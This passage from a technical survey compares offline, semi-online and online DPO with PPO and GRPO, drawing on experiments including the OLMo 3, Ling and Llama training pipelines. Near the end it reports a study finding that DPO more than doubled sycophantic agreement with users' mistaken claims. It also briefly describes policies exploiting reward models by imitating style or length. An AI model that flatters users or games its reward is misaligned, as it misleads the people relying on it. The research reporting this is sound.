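Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place all versions of DPO on one scale by $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO never refreshes this model, so $s$ is infinite. Iterated DPO refreshes it after each pass over a whole dataset, and Llama 3, which used six rounds, is near the offline end. Fully online DPO has $s = 1$, so every update uses responses from the latest policy. Lanchantin and colleagues call the values in between semi-online.

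One round has the same steps wherever it falls on the scale:

1. Copy the current policy's weights into the model that generates responses.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Score or compare the responses, and make the best one the chosen response and the worst one the rejected response. Skip the prompt if they all tie.
4. Take $s$ DPO updates on these pairs and return to step 1.

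The reference model can stay frozen at the SFT model or be updated each round. Updating it lets the policy move further from the SFT model, as in Xu and colleagues' version of PPO.

Step 4 uses a small mathematical shortcut. The policy appears in the DPO loss and also determines which responses enter it, so a full gradient would have two parts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, keep only the part from the loss and treat the sampled pair as fixed data.

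Fresh samples can correct policy B from the earlier three-response example, which gave 81% of its probability to the unjudged response $y_3$. Two draws from policy B produce $y_3$ and one of the other responses 31% of the time. If the reward model scores $y_3$ correctly, training on each of these pairs makes $y_3$ less likely.

However, ranking responses discards some of the information in the reward model's scores. If response A scores one point above response B, A must be labelled as chosen 73% of the time for DPO to push the two the right distance apart. If a program always labels A as chosen, the DPO loss keeps falling however unlikely B becomes, so the learning rate and the length of the run determine where the policy stops. Labelling A as chosen in a random 73% of cases would in principle restore the shared objective's optimum, but would make the labels noisier. PPO avoids the problem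 because it uses the scores themselves.

### Who labels the new pairs

New responses need new labels, and the source of those labels determines whether the preference data are still fixed. Meta paid people to compare responses in each round of Llama 3, which added new information about preferences. A reward model fitted to the original pairs adds none, so using it to label the new responses is the setup comparable to PPO on fixed preference data. Labels can also come from an outside judge, such as a program that checks mathematical answers, a larger language model, or a reward model trained on other preferences, all of which add information that the original pairs lack.

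A developer can do without a separate reward model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model labels the pairs for later rounds. Every label still derives from the original pairs. But the implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, so labeling this way probably produces more errors.

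### The same pairs and the same loss

The most careful test of sampling on fixed preference data comes from Google DeepMind. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, wanted one loss that works both online and offline, which rules out PPO. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target $c$:

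$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - c\big)^2$$

A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets in place of human annotators. Offline IPO trained a policy directly on these pairs. For online IPO, the researchers first trained a second preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's own samples. This second model and the policies each had 770 million parameters. Finally, the larger preference model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts.

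Online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summarisation and helpfulness and narrower for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Differences in tuning can't easily explain the gap. The offline results include a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while online IPO ran with a single configuration, tuned for summarisation in earlier work.

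Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. The obvious one is coverage, since an online run sees many more kinds of response than the original pairs contain. To isolate it, they saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on those pairs in random order. Training in the original order would repeat the online run exactly. Random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm. Coverage is therefore not enough, because the policy also needs to train on the right responses while it is still likely to write them.

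The researchers also sampled pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote far better responses than the SFT model, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs still barely improved on the SFT model. It worked much better when one response in each pair came from the SFT model and the other from an early online checkpoint. These results seem to conflict with the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The findings could both hold if quality helps only when the policy could already plausibly generate the response.

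The separate preference model ranked the training pairs more accurately than the offline policies did (70% to 90%, compared with a peak of about 70%), which is a third possible explanation for the online policies' better responses. But among policies, ranking accuracy hardly predicted the quality of the writing. The online policies ranked the original pairs no better than chance and still wrote the better responses. A developer who judges a DPO run by how well the policy ranks preference pairs could easily pick the wrong checkpoint.

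Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. The researchers also replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training kept its lead on most of the datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online pairs now matched it quite well. Coverage thus seems enough to explain online training's lead when the policy imitates the better response, but not when the loss contrasts two responses.

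These experiments used T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and took preferences from a neural network instead of people. They show that sampling can matter a great deal when the labelled pairs and the loss stay the same, but they don't measure how much of PPO's lead over DPO is due to sampling.

### When fresh samples help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argue that the need for new samples depends on how often the reference model already writes the best responses. If it writes them often, old samples are enough. If it rarely does, training has to move the policy far from the reference model, whose samples soon become uninformative.

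They tested this with artificial preferences about length, so that they knew the true reward. In one task, shorter responses were better, so the best ones were unlike anything the reference model normally wrote. In another, the best length was the dataset's average. A third also rewarded short responses, but its preference pairs were mostly very short texts, which overlapped little with the reference model's output. In all three, the rewards came from a reward model trained on the preference pairs.

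The researchers varied how fresh the samples were by having PPO generate between 64 and 256 responses at a time and train on 64 per update, so larger batches contained staler samples. Fresher samples led to faster progress and shorter responses in both tasks that rewarded brevity, but made no real difference when the target was the average length.

DPO on fresh samples did better than both offline DPO and PPO in the two brevity tasks. At the average length, all the methods tied. The brevity results are the clearest case of DPO overtaking PPO when both use a reward model trained on the same pairs. Tajwar and colleagues caution that DPO on fresh samples won't always beat PPO. A preference for short text is also much simpler to learn than what people want from an assistant.

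Their experiments also suggest that the loss matters as well as the samples. Some methods, such as rejection sampling, only raise the probability of good responses, while DPO and PPO also lower the probability of bad ones. When all of these methods used the same kind of fresh samples from the current policy, DPO and PPO did better. Contrasting good with bad responses and using fresh samples each improved results, and doing both worked best.

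The researchers repeated the freshness test on instruction data, using a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model of human preferences. Fresher samples again gave higher rewards, but the researchers tested only REINFORCE, a simpler ancestor of PPO, and a weighted form of SFT, not DPO or PPO. Real preferences probably resemble the brevity tasks in that people tend to favour longer answers than the reference model writes, which also forces the policy to move away from that model.

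### A larger model as the annotator

The largest margins for online DPO come from Guo and colleagues, who trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google model from 2023. Their online DPO sampled two responses at every step and asked PaLM 2-L, a much larger version, which was better. Offline DPO used the existing human labels. Human raters compared the results:

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
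|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

In a four-way comparison on summaries, raters picked online DPO 58% of the time and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with human feedback 6% of the time. Going online gave similar gains for IPO and SLiC, a third loss of the same family, whose online versions beat their offline versions 65% and 71% of the time. This supports the view that the choice among such losses is secondary.

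But the comparison changed the labels as well as the samples. PaLM 2-L's labels carried information about good summaries that isn't in the recorded human choices. They also influenced the policy strongly, since prompting PaLM 2-L to prefer shorter responses cut the policy's average length from about 120 tokens to about 40. Better labels alone may improve a policy, so these margins are an upper limit on what fresh samples contributed.

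### GRPO and the semi-online results

By 2025, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) had largely taken PPO's place in experiments of this kind. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in 2024 and later used it for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, but its baseline is the average reward of $N$ responses to the same prompt:

$$A(y_i) = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)$$

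If one of four solutions to a problem is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates one for each token. With only two responses, the advantages are equal and opposite, so GRPO raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, as online DPO does. The main remaining difference is that the weight of the update depends on the gap in reward in GRPO, and on how well the policy already separates the pair in DPO.

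Lanchantin and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each answer, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. For general instructions, a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and each DPO pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

| Method | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
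|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered the score on two benchmarks and raised it on the third. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. The same interval was too unstable for general instructions, where the training set had only 1,000 prompts and 32 updates covered all of them.

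Offline DPO also trained on the starting model's own responses, labelled by the same judge, so the versions of DPO differed mainly in how old the samples were. The researchers also tried changing the loss by pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one and by adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, but neither change made a substantial difference.

Adding the NLL term to online or semi-online DPO on mathematics did not help either. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen responses lost little probability in these runs, so the term had little to correct. Pang and colleagues had found large gains from it in a single round of offline training. Fresh samples and the NLL term may therefore be partly interchangeable ways to keep the chosen responses from losing probability.

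The evidence about PPO and DPO on fixed preference data is only indirect. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run PPO, and their labels came from known answers and an outside reward model. They also used a single starting model, and their standard errors for mathematics reflect variation across repeated samples from the trained models, not across repeated training runs.

### Li's comparison of online and offline training

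At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO beat offline DPO by nine points on GSM8K but only tied with it on MATH. The tie is weaker evidence against online training than it looks, because all the models trained on GSM8K problems. It shows that the gain didn't carry over to harder problems. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on competition-style problems, the online methods had a clear lead on MATH-500.

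Sampling alone does not explain the gap on GSM8K either. Ordinary SFT on the dataset's worked solutions scored 54.4%, 5.3 points above DPO and 3.6 below online reinforcement learning. More than half of the gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning therefore remains when DPO is compared with SFT, which is also offline. SFT learned from correct human solutions, while DPO learned from pairs the model had generated itself.

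In Li's test of DPO variants, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Because there were many comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 to limit false positives. ORPO, which builds an SFT loss into preference training, averaged 4.1 points more than plain DPO, but its p-value was 0.013. Since even a lead of that size wasn't significant, the experiment can't rule out useful gains from changing the loss, but it does make claims of small gains from single runs hard to believe.

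Within online training, the choice of loss made a large difference. Two other versions of GRPO, which handle the probability ratio for whole responses differently, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at the same size. Fresh samples did not prevent the second result, which Li describes as a pathological failure with most updates clipped. That failure may be due more to the settings than to the method.

The study has a single author and no online results above 1.5 billion parameters. A bug in how random seeds were handled made many of the original runs identical. Li fixed it, reran the main offline comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters, and got the same ranking. His online runs used no KL penalty, so they did not optimise the objective that PPO and DPO share.

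### Errors in the reward model

Tang and colleagues found that their small preference model, fitted to old pairs, became less accurate, as judged by their large one, as the policy moved away from those pairs during online training. The policy's win rate also eventually fell as its KL divergence grew. Guo and colleagues raise the same objection to labelling with a reward model, because the reward model is trained only on old samples but is used to label new ones.

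In one online DPO experiment, researchers used Athene-RM-8B as the reward model. It overrated length, so responses grew longer during training, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Training on general instructions alone also cut the model's score on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Fresh human labels would limit such damage, but the methods would then no longer be compared on the same preference data. PPO depends on the same kind of reward model, so these problems are a reason to prefer offline DPO to both online methods, but not to prefer PPO to online DPO.

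### Loss of diversity

Online training can also make a model's responses too uniform. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues saw the entropy of the next-token distribution collapse under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. This entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably prevent the collapse. The decline was milder on general instructions. Offline DPO showed no collapse, but the measurement couldn't have detected one because it used samples from the generating model, which never changes in offline training.

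DPO has less to learn from when responses are similar in quality, because each pair needs a better response and a worse one. If a policy solves a problem half the time, eight attempts will nearly always include both a success and a failure. If it succeeds 95% of the time, all eight attempts succeed about two-thirds of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to DPO or GRPO. In one run with mixed data, roughly half the mathematics prompts in each batch produced no usable pair.

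Response length also collapsed when the researchers kept the reference model frozen during online DPO on mathematics, and the validation reward fell with it. Updating the reference model along with the generating model reduced this risk.

### How much of DPO's cost advantage remains

Online DPO loses much of DPO's compute advantage because it needs a judge, which usually means training a reward model first, and has to generate text during training. By the earlier count of forward passes, eight responses to one prompt take 80 units of compute with PPO, 48 with GRPO, and 24 with online DPO, which generates and scores all eight but trains on only two. An offline DPO update on one recorded pair takes 8.

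By the earlier count, online DPO needs about 160 GB of memory for networks of 8 billion parameters, the same as GRPO and 128 GB less than PPO.

The count of forward passes understates the GPU time that generation takes. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours and an offline DPO run took 0.33. Online DPO would need most of the same generation time if it sampled as many responses. Semi-online DPO can reduce the waiting, because the generating model doesn't change between refreshes and the responses for all $s$ updates can be produced in parallel. PPO can also reuse samples to some extent. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' brevity experiments, eight updates on each sample did about as well as one. The saving from semi-online DPO therefore depends on how many updates it can make between refreshes, which was at least 100 for mathematics but far fewer for general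 instructions.

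## Training pipelines that use both DPO and reinforcement learning

The Tülu 3 team chose DPO over PPO for learning from preferences, then added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the reward came from a program that checked the model's answers. Several open pipelines have since combined DPO and reinforcement learning, so their developers have to decide what each stage is for and which one comes last.

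One view is that DPO and reinforcement learning serve different purposes. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between training on responses from other sources and training on the model's own responses. In their view, offline preference training such as DPO usually reshapes behaviour the model can already produce, while reinforcement learning often improves the responses the model actually writes and, with strong guidance, can also make hard-to-reach reasoning accessible. Published scores support the idea that the methods serve different purposes, though not exactly the ones Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe.

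### Which stage comes last

The order differs between developers:

| Model | Stages after pretraining | Purpose of DPO | Source of the DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Matching people's preferences | Responses from a pool of models, ranked by GPT-4o |
| Ling (March 2025) | SFT and DPO in repeated cycles | Helpfulness and harmlessness, then reliable reasoning, then formatting | Sampled responses, scored by a judge model and a reward model |
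| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO | Light final adjustment | Not published |
| OLMo 3 Think (late 2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Better reasoning | Chosen responses from a large Qwen3 model, rejected ones from a tiny one |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (late 2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | General ability, chat and brevity | The same two models, plus GPT-judged pairs and multi-turn dialogues |

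Meta's Llama 2 ended post-training with PPO. Llama 3 ended with DPO and had no online reinforcement learning, as Lambert and Timbers note in their course slides. Llama 4 used online reinforcement learning and then DPO, according to both Meta's announcement, quoted in the online notes *llama 4*, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of public material. The announcement adds that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model". Meta probably meant that a heavily finetuned model writes much the same response every time, which leaves reinforcement learning few differences to learn from. Meta published no scores for either order of DPO and reinforcement learning.

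Ant Group's Ling has no separate online stage, so its post-training also ends with DPO. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes cycles in which the best model so far improves the data for the next round of SFT and DPO.

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 all use reinforcement learning as the last stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage helped OLMo 2 consistently across model sizes. All three projects come from the Allen Institute for AI and share staff, so their agreement is closer to one team's experience than to three independent findings. Ivison and Lambert, who found PPO slightly ahead of DPO in their 2024 study, are both core contributors to OLMo 3.

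Researchers were still running DPO before reinforcement learning in 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran the last two stages of OLMo 3 Instruct 7B from the released checkpoints, with one pass of DPO and then 450 steps of GRPO. Other developers skip one or both stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning models OpenThinker3 and s1 used only SFT, while SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning.

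This comparison covers only developers who publish their recipes. *Tulu 3* notes that most successful post-trained models come with limited information about their data, code or recipes. The order of DPO and reinforcement learning in these open pipelines doesn't show which method closed laboratories use last.

### What each stage added

Ettinger and colleagues publish scores for four models after every stage. The table averages the 17 scores reported for all four, which cover mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety.

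| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 41.3 | 48.7 | 52.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 50.3 | 60.6 | 66.2 |

Both stages raised the average every time. The Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, gained about 2 points from DPO. The Instruct models, which answer directly, gained 7 to 10 points. Their SFT checkpoints were much weaker at mathematics, so they had more to learn from good solutions.

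After the first release, the team extended Think 32B's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps and called the result OLMo 3.1 Think. The average score rose another 2.9 points, to 76.3. About 70% of that gain came from two of the 17 scores, safety and IFBench. IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions with constraints that were not in the training prompts.

The averages hide a conflict between the stages. Here are two scores for Think 32B:

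| Stage | IFEval (checked by a program) | AlpacaEval 2 (judged by a model) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 69.1 |

DPO improved chat but slightly harmed precise instruction following, while reinforcement learning improved instruction following and harmed chat. By the end of the long reinforcement learning run, the chat score had fallen back to its level after SFT. Instruct 32B lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 during reinforcement learning, although Think 7B gained 1.5. A short DPO stage at the end, as in Llama 4, might restore some of the lost chat quality, but the OLMo team's published ablation doesn't include that order.

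DPO alone raised Ling's average across seven mathematics and exam benchmarks from 62.1 after SFT to 64.6 after the main DPO training, and to 66.7 after an extra DPO phase for formatting. In that last phase, both responses in a pair contained the same reasoning and differed only in layout. The team masked everything except the formatting so that DPO would not penalise sound reasoning in the rejected response. The gain from this phase probably came more from answers that the marking program could now read than from new mathematical ability. The phase raised the score on a Chinese college entrance exam by 6.6 points, but the MATH score by only 0.5.

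### Pairs built for contrast

To build the preference pairs for OLMo 3 Think, the team took the chosen response to each of 200,000 prompts from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody judged the individual pairs, and the team relied on the larger model being better on average. The team calls this approach delta learning because the useful signal lies in the difference between the two responses.

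To test it, they compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses alone, starting from a development version of the 7B model.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| OLMo 3 development checkpoint after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
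| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its score by 5.8 points, while training it to prefer them over much worse ones raised it by 2.6. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were weaker than what the model had already seen in SFT. An NLL term would probably be a bad idea on this dataset, since it rewards the same imitation that lowered the score. This fits Xiong and colleagues' work, which suggests that the term helps only while a model can still improve from SFT.

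Contrast between the chosen and rejected responses also mattered for OLMo 3 Instruct. The team first updated the method behind Tülu 3's pairs, using a newer judge and better models to write the responses. This did no better than the old OLMo 2 pairs (55.4 against 55.5 on average), apparently because nearly all the responses were now good. Including weak models' responses in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. The Qwen3 pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4.

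These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen response matters most, because the team made progress by making the rejected response worse. They are more consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO goes wrong on pairs with similar responses.

The preference pairs also limit what we can learn from OLMo 3 about DPO and PPO. The label in a Qwen3 pair shows which model wrote each response, not which one somebody preferred. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn little more than to recognise a large model's style, and PPO could then exploit the reward model by imitating that style. DPO may suit this kind of data better, but the published comparisons don't include PPO on the same pairs.

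### Removing DPO or reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on whether a pipeline needs both methods is an ablation on Think 7B. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning starting from the SFT model and from the DPO model.

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
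| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The gains from DPO and reinforcement learning are nearly additive. DPO adds 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, while reinforcement learning adds 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it. If both stages made the same improvements, the second should have added much less.

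The scores come from a single training run. The team's figures for evaluation noise imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points for the difference between two of these averages, so that noise probably doesn't explain the gains. Scores from another training run could still differ by more than 0.3 points.

The advantage of starting from the DPO model rather than the SFT model persisted most on benchmarks that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as AlpacaEval. Runs from both models reached about the same score on a mathematics benchmark that the training targeted directly. A longer run from the SFT model might therefore close more of the gap.

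DPO may also help the next stage by making successes more common, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all fail. If DPO raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 15%, the share of eight-response groups with at least one success rises from 34% to 73%.

The OLMo team measured something similar with pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. On competition mathematics, the DPO model had a higher pass@K than the SFT model for every K up to 32. The account by Zhao and colleagues fits this result less well. If DPO had only made existing solutions more frequent, the DPO model's lead should have shrunk as K grew. Training on the Qwen3 pairs seems to have helped the model find some solutions that the SFT model hardly ever found.

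The result also qualifies Meta's warning about over-constrained models. OLMo 3's next-token distribution had lower entropy after DPO, but the DPO model was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Meta used different models and data, so its experience with Llama 4 may have differed.

The DPO checkpoint with the best scores isn't necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Large models tend to write longer responses, so training on the preference pairs for OLMo 3 Instruct made the model wordy. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from the wordier checkpoint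 tended to become unstable earlier. The team suspects that, for the 7B model, concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit on responses.

Ling's developers tried to control response length through the DPO loss but dropped the approach because mathematics and coding scores were lower than with plain DPO. Their pipeline had no later reinforcement learning stage that might have recovered the lost points.

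### What verifiable rewards changed

PPO on fixed preferences is limited by its reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the labelled pairs. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem because they work equally well on responses unlike anything in the training data. For mathematics, OLMo 3's training program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code it runs tests, and for instructions it checks each constraint, such as a word limit.

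The OLMo team could therefore train much harder against this reward. They removed the KL penalty and saw no over-optimisation or instability. Performance was still improving when they ended the long Think 32B run for lack of compute.

Checks also supply new information throughout training, whereas a reward model's scores add no new judgements. A set of 200,000 preference pairs contains 200,000 judgements of existing texts. The reinforcement learning data for OLMo 3 Think include about 83,000 prompts for mathematics, code and precise instructions. With eight responses to each prompt, one pass would produce about 670,000 judgements, all of the policy's own recent responses.

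The success of reinforcement learning in these pipelines is very weak evidence on whether PPO beats DPO on fixed preference data. In OLMo 3, the DPO and reinforcement learning stages differ in prompts, source of responses and reward as well as algorithm. The final stage also uses a modified GRPO, not PPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave online DPO and GRPO the same answer checks, they did about equally well on mathematics.

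DPO can also use correctness checks offline. Among problems with definite answers, Ling's developers kept those the model solved in roughly 20% to 60% of attempts, so that both good and bad responses were available. They then used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses to form pairs.

The extra information takes far more compute to obtain. A DPO run for the 32B Think model took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours (64 GPUs for up to 18 hours), while the extension of its reinforcement learning took about 113,000 (224 GPUs for 21 days). Most of the reinforcement learning compute went to generating responses. The team used 20 servers to generate them and 8 to train on them, and the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting. DPO therefore adds little compute to a pipeline that already includes reinforcement learning, which may be a better explanation for its continued use than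 any advantage over PPO.

### What still depends on preferences

No program can check whether an answer is tactful, whether it helps the person who asked, or whether the model should have refused a borderline request. Training only on what a program can check may make the model worse in these respects. When the OLMo team trained on precise instructions alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose.

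They limited the damage by adding general chat to the reinforcement learning data, at about 20% of the prompts for Think and 29% for Instruct. A Qwen3 32B model scores each chat response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Part of the final stage is therefore also preference learning, with another model as the judge. This did not fully protect chat quality, since the AlpacaEval scores of the 32B models still fell.

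Refusals in OLMo 3 depend mainly on SFT and DPO. About 10% of the DPO prompts for Instruct concern safety, while the reinforcement learning data have no safety category. However, DPO lowered the safety score of Instruct 32B from 92.1 to 88.9, and the long run of reinforcement learning on Think 32B raised its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6. The cause of that increase is unclear, though the chat judge may have rewarded refusals.

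Human taste also affected the result, because the OLMo team chose checkpoints partly by a "vibe test", in which they read each one's answers to a set of questions. For the Instruct model, they ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, the one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but whose answers read better.

A fault that a model learns from preference pairs can persist through reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, or going along with a user's mistaken claims, after each training stage of OLMo 3 7B. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Checks on mathematics, code and word limits don't penalize this behavior. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the Qwen3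 pairs alone, so the fault depends partly on how developers build the pairs.
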